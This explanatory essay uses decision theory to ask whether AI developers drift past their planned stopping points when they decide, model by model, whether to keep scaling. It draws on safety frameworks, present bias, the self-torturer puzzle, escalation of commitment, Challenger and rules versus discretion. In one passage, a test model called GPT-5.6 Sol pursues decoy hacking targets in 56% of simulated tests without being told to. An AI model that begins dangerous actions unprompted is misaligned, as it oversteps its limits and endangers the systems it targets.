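# Dynamic inconsistency in stage-by-stage choices about continuing AI scaling

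## How AI developers decide, stage by stage, whether to keep scaling

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make their AI models more capable by scaling, which means training each new model with more computing power, more or better data, and improved methods. After each model, they decide again whether to build a stronger one, rather than settling in advance how far to go. Since 2023, several companies have published plans for what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Decision theorists have long studied what happens to such plans when the time comes to act on them. A decision-maker who abandons a plan at that point, without having learned anything the plan did not already account for, is dynamically inconsistent. People disagree about whether AI developers behave this way and whether they would do better with a policy fixed in advance.

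OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) grades risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including cybersecurity. It gives an example in which staff discover a better way of prompting and forecast that a model now in training will reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months. In the example, the company then stops training and developing that model until safeguards can hold the risk at "high" or below.

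Something close to the example happened in 2026, when OpenAI reached a danger level and had to choose again what to do, although it had written down its response in 2023. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had slowed its scaling, partly because of Astra and partly because of a separate security incident, and that it would revise the framework itself. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model to users two days later.

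### What a safety framework commits a developer to

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR wanted each developer to state what level of capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions further scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improved. It did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough. Anthropic adopted the name for its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to an updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), but only eight had included conditions for halting development and nine for halting deployment.

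Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the form: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place. Karnofsky (2024), who later led a rewrite of Anthropic's RSP, adds that the developer delays if Y is not ready, which is the expensive part of the commitment. X is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards or a decision to stop.

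Astra crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 version. A model meets this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. At the lower "high" threshold, OpenAI may keep developing a model under suitable security but must have safeguards against misuse before release. At "critical", safeguards must also be in place during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be, so OpenAI said that at this threshold it would "halt further development" until it had specified them.

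In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became critical. This advance notice that the terms would probably change weakens the promise to halt and makes it harder to judge later whether OpenAI kept it.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board can reverse leadership's decisions. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance at Anthropic. If the case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk (the risk one developer adds given the risk others already impose), the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, must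 approve the published risk report.

Amendments to OpenAI's framework go through the same people as decisions under it, so those who have to follow the plan can rewrite it. A company with a published plan may therefore in practice be following something close to a stage-by-stage rule, deciding again at each capability level whether to continue or stop.

### The choice as a tree

Decision theorists draw a sequence of choices as a tree, in which some forks are choices and others are points where evidence arrives. With only one model and one test, a developer's tree might look like the one below. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome seems to the developer at time 0. S is the foreseen situation in which the test shows that the new model has reached the danger level.

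```
TIME 0
 |
 +-- stop now ..................................    0
 |
 +-- continue --> test the new model
                    |
                    +-- no danger (chance 1/2) ..  +10
                    |
                    +-- S: danger  (chance 1/2)
                          |
                        TIME 1
                          +-- stop ..............   -2
                          +-- continue ..........  -20
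```

At time 0, the best plan is to continue now and stop if S arrives. This plan has an even chance of +10 or −2, so its expected value is 4, compared with 0 for stopping immediately and −5 for continuing regardless of the test result. But if the developer will prefer to continue once S arrives, what it should do at time 0 depends on how it treats this change of preference.

A naive chooser takes the path that looks best today and assumes that it will follow that path to the end. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want at each later fork, rules out the paths that it would not follow, and picks the best of the rest. A resolute chooser also starts down the path that looks best today, but keeps to it at a later fork even though it would then prefer something else, because it adopted that plan.

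The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with Ulysses, who would most like to hear the sirens unbound and then sail home. A naive Ulysses stays unbound and never gets home. A sophisticated Ulysses foresees this and orders his crew to tie him to the mast, which is humiliating but gets him home. This is precommitment, which means arranging in advance for a later choice to be impossible, penalized or made by someone else. If a developer could precommit at a loss of 1 on the scale above, the results would be as follows.

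| Chooser | At time 0 | If S arrives | Average value, judged at time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Continues, expecting to stop at S | Continues | −5 |
| Sophisticated, with no means of precommitment | Stops | Does not arise | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with precommitment | Continues, having tied its hands | Stops | 3 |
| Resolute | Continues, planning to stop at S | Stops | 4 |

The resolute chooser does best, which explains the appeal of the idea, but philosophers disagree about whether it makes sense. The objection in the *Decision Theory* entry is that choosing against one's own all-things-considered preference seems to defy the notion of preference. If keeping its word matters to a developer, that should already show in the value it places on stopping at S, and then the developer isn't overriding a preference at all. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports the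 case on the other side. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have each argued that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if the payoffs stay exactly as they were. (Bratman has since moved towards saying that the plan puts pressure on the preference itself.)

Hey and Lotito's *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* used an experiment to sort dynamically inconsistent subjects into the three types. Most were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. A company differs from these individuals, and from Ulysses, in at least one relevant way. If its advisory group has yearly terms, the people who face S may not be the people who planned for it.

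### What counts as dynamic inconsistency

A developer is dynamically inconsistent if it rejects, when a foreseen situation arrives, the action it had judged best for exactly that situation, without having learned anything further. In symbols, let V₀(a | S) be the value that the developer gives to action a at time 0, on the supposition that S has arrived. Inconsistency towards continuing requires all of the following:

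- V₀(stop | S) > V₀(continue | S);
- S arrives, and the developer continues;
- at that point the developer knows what it knew at time 0, plus the fact that S has arrived, and nothing else.

In standard decision theory, this can't happen to a chooser who has stable values and who, on observing S, adopts the beliefs it previously held conditional on S. The value of each action at time 1 is then V₀(a | S), so the ranking can't flip. If the ranking does flip and the developer has learned nothing besides S, either its values have changed or it has updated its beliefs badly.

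The condition about knowledge is the hard one to apply. Plans describe situations coarsely ("critical in cybersecurity"), while testing a real model produces thousands of results that nobody could have listed in advance. Almost any developer that departs from its plan can therefore point to something it didn't know when it made the plan. Each reason given has to be judged by whether the developer would have planned differently had it known that fact at the time.

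New information is the most respectable reason for a developer to change its plan. Tests may show that a threshold marks a less dangerous level than people had feared, or that a safeguard works far better than expected. A developer that changes its plan for these reasons is learning, which is not inconsistent. The case is slightly different when the original plan required the evidence. In 2023 OpenAI required dependable evidence that a critical model would not start dangerous tasks unless someone told it to. In 2026 the company placed decoy targets in simulated hacking tests. Its earlier model GPT‑5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, while OpenAI reports that Astra did so in none. Going ahead because of such a result may follow the plan, provided the result is good enough to meet the condition.

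A developer can also come to weigh the same outcomes differently without learning anything new. The *Dynamic Choice* entry describes the best-studied mechanism. People often discount future rewards in such a way that they come to prefer a small reward to a larger, later one as the small one gets close. For example, someone sincerely plans to save for retirement but spends each month's contribution when payday arrives. Similarly, a developer might find a release easy to forgo three years ahead but very hard to forgo the week before launch. These reversals are plain cases of dynamic inconsistency. Calling a choice dynamically inconsistent doesn't settle whether it is wrong, though, because values can also shift after careful thought, and a developer might be able to defend the new ones.

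When other developers change their conduct, whether it is inconsistent to drop a plan depends on what the plan assumed. If a developer promised to stop in S on the assumption that its competitors would hold back, and one of them races ahead, the developer is in a different situation from S. If the plan included an escape clause, a provision stating when the developer may set a commitment aside, then using the clause is following the plan. OpenAI's 2025 framework has such a clause. It lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer, and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. But a developer is inconsistent if it foresaw the race when it made the promise and later gives the same race as its reason to go on,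 because it has learned nothing new. In February 2026, Anthropic cited its competitors when it removed its promise to pause, and people still argue over how firm that promise had been.

### Ratchets

A ratchet is a series of changes that go in one direction and are not reversed. Ratchets and dynamic inconsistency can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a developer that keeps loosening its thresholds looks like one that keeps breaking its commitments.

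A developer that raises the same threshold three times in three years, each time because careful tests showed the old level to be harmless, has created a ratchet, but it has not been inconsistent, because each change came from learning. A developer that planned to stop at S but continues at S for no new reason has been inconsistent once. If it regrets this and restores the old rule for the next model, there is no ratchet. A developer can also be inconsistent in the direction of caution. If it planned to continue at S but halts in alarm, although S is just what it expected, it is equally inconsistent.

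Anthropic (2023) keeps a public list of the versions of its RSP, eight of them by May 2026, and the changes have not all moved in the same direction. A May 2025 change loosened a security standard by excluding more kinds of insider threat from its scope, while an April 2026 change gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to have outsiders review the company's risk reports. A single part of the policy, such as the conditions for pausing, could still have moved in only one direction. Inconsistency is harder to establish than direction, because it depends on what the company knew and valued on two different dates, which the list doesn't record.

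### Four positions

Views on what developers should do fall into four camps. The first holds that deciding stage by stage tends to favour continuing, so a developer ends up scaling past the point where it meant to stop. The second wants developers to commit to a decision in advance or let someone else make it. The third defends deciding afresh at each stage, because the developer then knows more than it did when it wrote its plan. The fourth would make each developer's commitments depend on what its competitors do.

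## The case that stage-by-stage decisions drift towards continuing

Under certain conditions, a developer could decide from scratch what to do after every model and still do exactly what it had originally planned. Deciding again at each capability level therefore doesn't by itself make a developer go further than it meant to, and anyone who expects drift, as the first camp does, has to explain which of those conditions fails.

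### When deciding again changes nothing

In the 1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman developed a way to solve long chains of decisions, based on what he called the principle of optimality. If a plan is the best one available at the start, then wherever the first decision leads, the rest of the plan is still the best one from there. In symbols, let V(s) be the most that a developer can expect to get from situation s onwards. Then:

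V(s) = the highest value, over all possible actions a, of r(s, a) + δ × E[V(s′)]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate payoff from action a in situation s, s′ is the situation that follows, and E is the average over random outcomes. The developer multiplies value by δ, a fixed number between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. The past affects the decision only through the current situation, so a developer that solves this equation once at the start gets the same answer as one that solves it again at every stage.

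The invented tree in the previous section works this way. Suppose the developer makes no plan. If it reaches S, it stops, because stopping is worth −2 and continuing is worth −20. It can foresee this at time 0, so it goes ahead, as the best plan required.

Deciding stage by stage works only if the developer values outcomes the same way throughout, discounts the future at a constant rate, and looks all the way ahead rather than one step. Other people's expectations about its later choices must also not affect the outcome, a condition that Kydland and Prescott showed can fail for governments.

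### Present bias

Economists have studied the discounting condition since the 1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who makes the best possible plan for spending a fixed sum over time and then keeps reconsidering it. Strotz proved that, when everything turns out as expected, this person will stick to the plan if they weight a satisfaction t periods away by kᵗ, for some constant k. They care about 1957 relative to 1958 just as much in 1957 as in 1956, so they have no reason to change how they divide spending between the two years. If the weights depend on distance from the present in any other way, the best plan generally changes as time passes, even if nothing else has happened.

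Strotz supposed that most people are born giving extra weight to the immediate present, and learn from parents and social pressure to behave more consistently. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* modelled consumers who discount steeply over the near future and more gently after that. Their preferences are dynamically inconsistent, which gives them a reason to restrict their own future choices. A common simplification gives the present full weight and multiplies everything later by the same factor.

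Suppose, with invented numbers, that continuing to the next model brings a developer a benefit of 6 immediately and a loss of 10 one period later. The developer gives full weight to the present and half weight to all later periods.

| When the developer judges | Benefit of continuing | Cost of continuing | Total | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One period before the choice | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | −2 | Stop |
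| At the moment of choice | 6 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | +1 | Continue |

The developer plans to stop but then continues, even though it has learned nothing new in the meantime. With these payoffs, its preference reverses whenever the weight on later periods is below 0.6.

Impatience alone would not have this effect. Suppose the developer instead discounts at a constant rate, halving the value of costs and benefits with each period of delay. One period before the choice, the benefit is worth 3 and the cost 2.5, so the developer plans to continue, and it still wants to when the time comes. Its preferences are consistent over time, even if critics might call it reckless.

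If the same choice comes up with every model, a naive developer continues each time while sincerely planning to stop at the next model. Strotz noticed the same habit in people who resolve to give up smoking or drinking and say "the next one is the last one."

It is less clear that a company can be present-biased. Strotz allowed that the decision-maker could be a firm, but his explanation of where the weights come from is about people. Executives whose pay or standing depends on the next launch may bring their own bias to the company's decisions. Present bias can also arise when consistent people disagree about how much to discount the future. For example, one director might multiply values by 0.9 for each period of delay and another by 0.2. In the example above, the first would always want to stop and the second would always want to continue. If the company averages their weights, it values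 continuing at −0.95 one period in advance and at +0.5 at the moment of choice, so it reverses its preference although neither director does.

Turnover makes a company still less like one person. Strotz compared an individual over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the income from an estate. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over, and he may favour different people from his predecessor. Turnover in a company might not lead to more scaling, since a new chief executive could also be more cautious than the last.

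A developer with present bias would readily agree to strict rules that take effect later. The strongest evidence of the bias would be if something unrelated, such as a chip shortage, delayed a launch by a year and the developer went back to thinking that it ought to stop. Anything it had learned about the model would be unlikely to explain that change of mind. A rushed launch is much weaker evidence because, as Ericson and Laibson point out, people can put a high priority on the present without being dynamically inconsistent or wanting to bind themselves.

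### Judging each step alone

A developer may also fail to look ahead, or may look ahead without adding up the risks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each new model brings an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, and that the developer approves any step whose added risk is small. The chance of at least one catastrophe in n steps is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% after five steps, 5.9% after six, 9.6% after ten and 39.5% after fifty. A developer that meant to keep the total below 5% would therefore exceed its limit at the sixth step, although that step carries the same 1% risk as each of the five before it.

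This simple argument for drift has a difficulty. A developer that reaches the sixth step has survived the first five and again faces a 1% risk. If each step also brings the same benefit, a developer that accepted the first has no reason under Bellman's equation to refuse the sixth. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a smoker for whom each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing cancer. They argue that standard theory then lets a smoker with stable preferences choose only between never smoking and always smoking. They find this hard to believe because smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems entirely sensible.

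The developer might set its 5% limit because it expects later steps to be more dangerous or less useful. In that case it doesn't need the limit, because it will eventually stop if it assesses each step honestly. Or it might set the limit because it cares about the total risk it imposes over the whole programme, in which case it has to keep a running total and take it into account at each stage. A stage-by-stage rule can include this total, but not if it only tests whether the next step is small.

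Warren Quinn's thought experiment in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), first published in 1990, involves no chance. A man wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn the dial up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every week he seems to have a good reason to take the money. Yet the high settings are so painful that he would give up his whole fortune to return to 0. He can foresee this, because each week he can try out all the settings before deciding.

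He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Philosophers call circular preferences like these intransitive. Bellman's method fails here because no set of numbers V(s) can rank the settings the way he does.

One solution is for the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance and stick to it. Michael Bratman defends this with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "no-regret condition", under which, other things equal, a rational planner doesn't change a plan in a way they will later regret. Bratman thinks that if the self-torturer abandons his plan to stop at 25, he has little reason to expect to stop before the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman disagree, because someone who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has more money and can't feel the difference. They also question why a rational person should expect to continue to the end of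 the dial, which is plainly unacceptable.

They propose instead that avoiding a life of pain is a vague project, like writing a book. No single hour of work is necessary to finish a book, and on many afternoons the writer would rather do something else, but a writer who always did something else would never finish. A person with such a project must do enough for it overall, and is permitted to work on it at a particular moment even when something else would be better for that moment alone. The self-torturer must stop at some acceptable point, and may stop at any of several, with or without a plan. On this view, a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

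If this is right, a developer can go one model past its planned stopping point without being irrational, but it has gone wrong if it never uses its permission to stop. The view also implies that assessing each step accurately is not enough to prevent this, because every assessment might correctly favour continuing.

Luke Elson defends the standard theory in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. He treats the puzzle as a version of the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough of them plainly does. That reasoning must contain a false step, even if nobody can say where. In the same way, if the whole series of turns leaves the self-torturer worse off, at least one turn must have done more harm than good.

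Elson considers a precise version in which the value of the money rises steadily and the pain grows faster and faster. The net benefit peaks at setting 10, so the self-torturer should take the money up to that setting and then stop. If his preferences are vague, the peak is a range of settings without sharp boundaries, and he should pick one within it. Elson admits that his account does not cover the hardest version of the puzzle, in which neighbouring settings feel exactly the same. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, finds both the plan-based reply and Tenenbaum and Raffman's reply incomplete.

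The first camp's argument is stronger if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, because on their account a developer could judge every step correctly and still go too far. On Elson's account, a developer that goes too far has misjudged the value of at least one step, and better assessments at each stage would help it. AI models differ from the dial in ways that favour Elson's account, since a new model can be noticeably more dangerous than the last one, and its developer can usually withdraw it.

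A developer that judges each step in isolation would compare each new model with the previous one, and seldom with the models it had when it made its commitments. It would also go further when progress comes in small steps than when the same progress comes in one leap. If a developer would have refused to go straight from its first model to its sixth but accepts each step between them, it is probably judging the steps in isolation.

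### A moving baseline

When developers judge a model by its marginal risk, the test becomes easier to pass as rivals release stronger models. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that two developers will each release a model if its risk of catastrophe is at most one percentage point above that of the other's latest model. The first releases a model with a 1% risk, the second releases one at 2%, and the first replies with one at 3%. By the tenth release, the risk has reached 10%, even though every model passed the test. If both had compared each model with a world in which neither had released anything, a 5% limit would have blocked the sixth release.

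There is a good argument for looking at marginal risk, because holding back a dangerous capability may prevent very little harm if a rival has already given the public the same capability. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a similar case without rivals. Barry has mild chronic back pain, equal to what he would feel at one of the settings on the dial. Scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he is permitted to accept, and arguably should. But if scientists all around his university were running similar experiments, he would also be permitted to refuse, because his choice would then be one of a series that could add up to serious pain.

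A developer's release decisions are also usually part of a series. The developer can correctly calculate a model's marginal risk and still not consider that the model will become part of the next developer's baseline. To account for that, it would have to predict how its rivals will respond and include the risk from their responses in its estimate.

OpenAI's 2025 escape clause, described earlier, requires the company to stay more protective than the rival whose release it is responding to. If every developer followed the same clause, no two of them could keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because the less protective one could not cite the other's conduct as a reason to go lower. A developer without such a clause could still lower its safeguards first, and the rest could then follow part of the way.

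This kind of drift need not be dynamically inconsistent if the developer said from the start that it would judge marginal risk and foresaw where this could lead. A developer is harder to defend if it sets an absolute limit and then, without new evidence, switches to a marginal one when it is about to reach the absolute limit.

A developer with a moving baseline will loosen its conditions soon after a rival releases something comparable, and will give that release as its reason. By the same reasoning, it should tighten its conditions when a rival withdraws a dangerous model or improves its safeguards, because its own marginal risk then goes up. A developer that only loosens its conditions in response to rivals is probably using those rivals as an excuse.

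### Escalation of commitment

In Bellman's equation, money already spent matters only if it has changed what the developer can do next. People often take it into account anyway. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, asked business students to act as executives and divide research money between parts of a company. When an investment did badly, students who had chosen it themselves tended to put more into it than students who had taken over someone else's choice. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, and a common explanation is that people want to justify their first decision.

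Later researchers have had mixed success reproducing the result. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek et al., 2021) found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. The preregistered experiments in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) partially supported Staw's claim about personal responsibility.

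There is better evidence that people cling to something because they have worked for it. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery and then offered to exchange it for one that was better in every respect, but 23% kept the worse lottery. The researchers attribute only about a third of the effect to people valuing things more once they own them.

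In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a real organisation because most earlier research had used students in controlled settings. They found some support, under certain conditions, for giving the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several ways to make people respond to bad news about a losing project. One of the most effective was to set a minimum target in advance and change policy if the project missed it. A capability threshold similarly ties a change of policy to a result, but it concerns danger rather than poor returns.

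Escalation of commitment would make a developer more willing to continue the more it had spent on a model. It would also make the executives who approved the training run keener to continue than colleagues who joined later. The one-year terms of OpenAI's advisory group could therefore help reduce it.

It's doubtful how far this research applies to scaling. Staw and his successors studied failing projects, whereas a model that reaches a danger threshold has usually succeeded at what its developer built it to do. A developer that spends more on such a model could simply be behaving like Białek's participants. Showing escalation would require a case where a developer invested more even though the prospects had worsened.

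### Normalisation of deviance

A group can also gradually come to accept a danger, without anyone deciding to lower the standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings should have sealed.

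Engineers had known for years that the rings were not working as designed. The rings were not supposed to erode at all, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated, concluded that the seal had a margin of safety, and approved further flights. When they found more damage after later flights, they raised the amount they considered acceptable. On the night before the final launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in such cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

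Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that the people involved had mostly followed the safety rules, although many had assumed that managers knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Those involved reviewed each problem through the proper procedure and recorded why it was acceptable, and each approval then became a precedent for the next.

A run of successes is some evidence of safety, so relaxing after several successes isn't always a mistake, but the evidence is weaker than it feels. The shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger accident. Even if the true risk had been 12% per flight, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of such a run. Similarly, an AI developer would have about a 90% chance of making ten releases without a catastrophe if each carried a 1% risk, and about a 35% chance if each carried a 10% risk.

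Vaughan's study shows how a careful organisation can arrive at a disastrous decision, but it can't show how often this happens. Vaughan chose the case because it ended in disaster, and many organisations presumably live with small anomalies for years without harm. The loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 makes it harder to dismiss Challenger as a freak event. NASA had again grown used to a known fault, this time foam that came off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle during launch. But both accidents involved the same agency and the same type of vehicle.

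At an AI developer, normalisation would mean that staff gradually came to accept test results that would once have held up a release, listing them as known issues. The developer might never formally change a threshold, because staff would instead change what they counted as reaching it. Its records would probably be in good order, with a review and a signed approval for every exception. An auditor who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure would miss the problem. To find it, the auditor would have to compare the results the developer accepts now with those it refused a few years earlier.

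## The case for binding the decision in advance

Present bias, escalation of commitment and the other causes of drift affect a developer while it is deciding whether to continue. A developer that expects this can try to decide earlier. It can use precommitment to restrict its later options, or keep those options open and resolve to follow its plan.

### The cost of the rope

Strotz used the story of Ulysses and the sirens as the epigraph for his paper on inconsistent spending plans, and Jon Elster later made it the standard example of precommitment. In Elster's view, people who bind themselves in advance are imperfectly rational and know it, whereas a perfectly rational Ulysses could have sailed past the sirens unbound.

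McClennen (1993) points out in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* that binding has drawbacks. Ulysses has to rely on other people, can't act while he is tied to the mast, and would be helpless if his crew mutinied. A developer that lets an outside body decide when it may resume training has similar problems. It must pay for the arrangement and trust the people who run it, and it may have to sit through a pause after tests have shown that the model is harmless.

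People who can't bind themselves may also have to give up the option they like most. In *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, Lotito retells an example by the economist Peter Hammond about someone considering an addictive drug. This person would most like to take it for a while and stop before it does any harm. They would rather never start than become an addict, but once they have started they will want to carry on. If they foresee this and can't bind themselves, the best they can do is never start. Taking the drug changes what the person wants. Training a powerful model might likewise change what a developer wants, because customers and investors could then be waiting for a product that did not exist when the developer made its plan.

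### Resolute choice without separability

McClennen thinks that a rational chooser can often do without the rope. He made the argument at length in a 1990 book and more briefly in the 1993 article. It applies to the tree described earlier, in which a developer plans to continue now and to stop if a test reveals danger (situation S):

1. A rational developer chooses by comparing outcomes. McClennen accepts this.
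2. That principle alone doesn't settle what to do at S, because the developer prefers stopping at S when it makes the plan and prefers continuing when S arrives.
3. Standard theory fills the gap with a principle called separability. At any point in the tree, the developer must do what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem and it had no history.
4. Given separability, the developer will continue at S, so it can't adopt the plan to stop there. It has to stop at the outset, which is worth 0 on the earlier scale, or pay for precommitment, which is worth 3.
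5. A developer that kept to its plan without precommitment would get 4. Only its habit of ignoring its own history prevents this, so it has a reason to give up the habit.

Suppose another company with the same preferences buys the model on the day S arrives. The buyer never made a plan, so it looks only at what lies ahead. Separability requires the original developer, had it kept the model, to do what the buyer does. McClennen rejects separability because he thinks having adopted a plan gives the original developer a reason the buyer lacks.

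Some defenders of separability argue that only present preferences can cause a present choice. McClennen replies that people can come to treat their plans as binding because they see the benefit, and that this attitude is still present when they act. Others find it obvious that consistency requires separability. He answers that, after forty years of debate, many people have the opposite intuition.

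McClennen's main argument builds on the usual case against naive choosers, who will accept a series of trades that leaves them with a sure loss. Decision theorists take this as sufficient reason to become sophisticated. But sophisticated choosers also end up worse off than they need to, because they spend resources on binding themselves or give up good plans. McClennen argues that, by the same standard, they should become resolute.

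The argument is weakest when S arrives, because the developer has already benefited from not precommitting and keeps that benefit whatever it does next. A critic can agree that it was good to be a developer that would stop at S and still ask why it should stop now. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen's answer is that the later self has an incentive to honour the plan when doing so is best for the earlier and later selves together. This will persuade a later self only if it cares about that joint result.

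McClennen allows a resolute chooser to drop a plan after learning something new about the outcomes. He also concedes that the case for resolute choice is weaker for people who doubt their own ability to choose rationally. A developer worried about present bias or escalation has this doubt, so it has a reason to bind its decision in advance despite the drawbacks.

### Plans that depend on what others expect

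In McClennen's example, the chooser's preferences change between planning and acting. The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even if preferences never change, the best plan can stop being the best option when the time comes to carry it out.

One of their examples is a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people do build there, its best response is to put up dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. If they had been sure that the government would leave the houses unprotected, they would have lived somewhere else. The government wants the same things throughout and makes the best choice at every step, yet the result is worse than if it could have committed itself in advance. Patents pose a similar problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone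 may copy it, but a government that refused patents for this reason would discourage later inventors.

In the general version, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂ in two successive periods, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and all four affect social welfare, S. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so the government chooses π₂ only for its effects from then on. A government choosing the whole plan in advance would also count:

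(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S, including its effect through x₂)

This term matters because people make their first-period choices, x₁, partly according to the second-period policy, π₂, that they expect. A government that waits until the second period to decide leaves the term out, so it will generally choose a different policy unless the term is zero.

Kydland and Prescott applied this to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

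unemployment = normal rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 1 and that inflation of x% does as much harm as x²/4 extra points of unemployment. If people expect no inflation, the government can create 2% inflation, which reduces unemployment by 2 points and does harm equivalent to 1 point, for a net gain of 1. But people who understand the government's incentives will expect the 2%, so unemployment will stay at its normal rate and the country will still suffer the harm from inflation. If everyone knew the government was bound to zero inflation, unemployment would be the same and the country would avoid that harm.

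Kydland and Prescott stress that such a government considers the whole future each time it decides, so it isn't short-sighted. The problem arises because nothing makes later officials consider how expectations of what they would do affected earlier decisions. It doesn't require selfishness or conflict. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it can arise even in a society of identical households.

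Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone could see when officials departed from them. They also recommended procedures that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, Congress could set rules for taxes and the money supply that took effect only after two years.

### A safeguard that may be late

A developer can have the same problem with its own staff. Suppose it is training a model that will need a new safeguard, and having the safeguard ready on time is worth 10. If the safeguard is late, the developer loses 5 by pausing until it is ready and 3 by continuing without it. These numbers are invented, and the 3 includes the expected harm from an unprotected model.

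The developer can adopt a rule that it will pause if the safeguard is late, or it can use its discretion when the time comes. If staff believe the rule, they have more reason to finish on time, and managers have more reason to give them the people and computing power they need. The rule is then a forcing function, a public goal or deadline that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise put off. Let p be the chance that the safeguard is ready on time if staff believe the rule, and q the chance if they expect the developer to use its discretion. Then:

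Value of the rule = 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

Value of discretion = 10q − 3(1 − q) = 13q − 3

| Policy | Chance the safeguard is ready | Value if ready | Value if late | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause rule that staff believe and the developer keeps | 0.8 | 10 | −5 | 7 |
| Discretion | 0.4 | 10 | −3 | 2.2 |
| Pause rule that staff believe and the developer breaks | 0.8 | 10 | −3 | 7.4 |

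The rule is much better than discretion, but once the safeguard is late, pausing leaves the developer 2 worse off than continuing. The developer would do best if it could fool its staff into expecting a pause, as the last row shows. But staff who can work out the payoffs will expect it to continue, and the chance that the safeguard is ready will fall back to 0.4.

To find how much the rule must improve readiness to be worth having, set the two values equal:

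15p − 5 = 13q − 3, so p = (13q + 2)/15

If q is 0.4, the break-even value of p is 0.48, so the rule is better than discretion if it raises the chance of readiness by more than 8 percentage points. In general, the required increase is 2(1 − q)/15, which is never more than about 13 points. But if the rule does not affect readiness, it is worse than discretion whenever there is any chance of delay, because the developer loses 5 instead of 3 each time.

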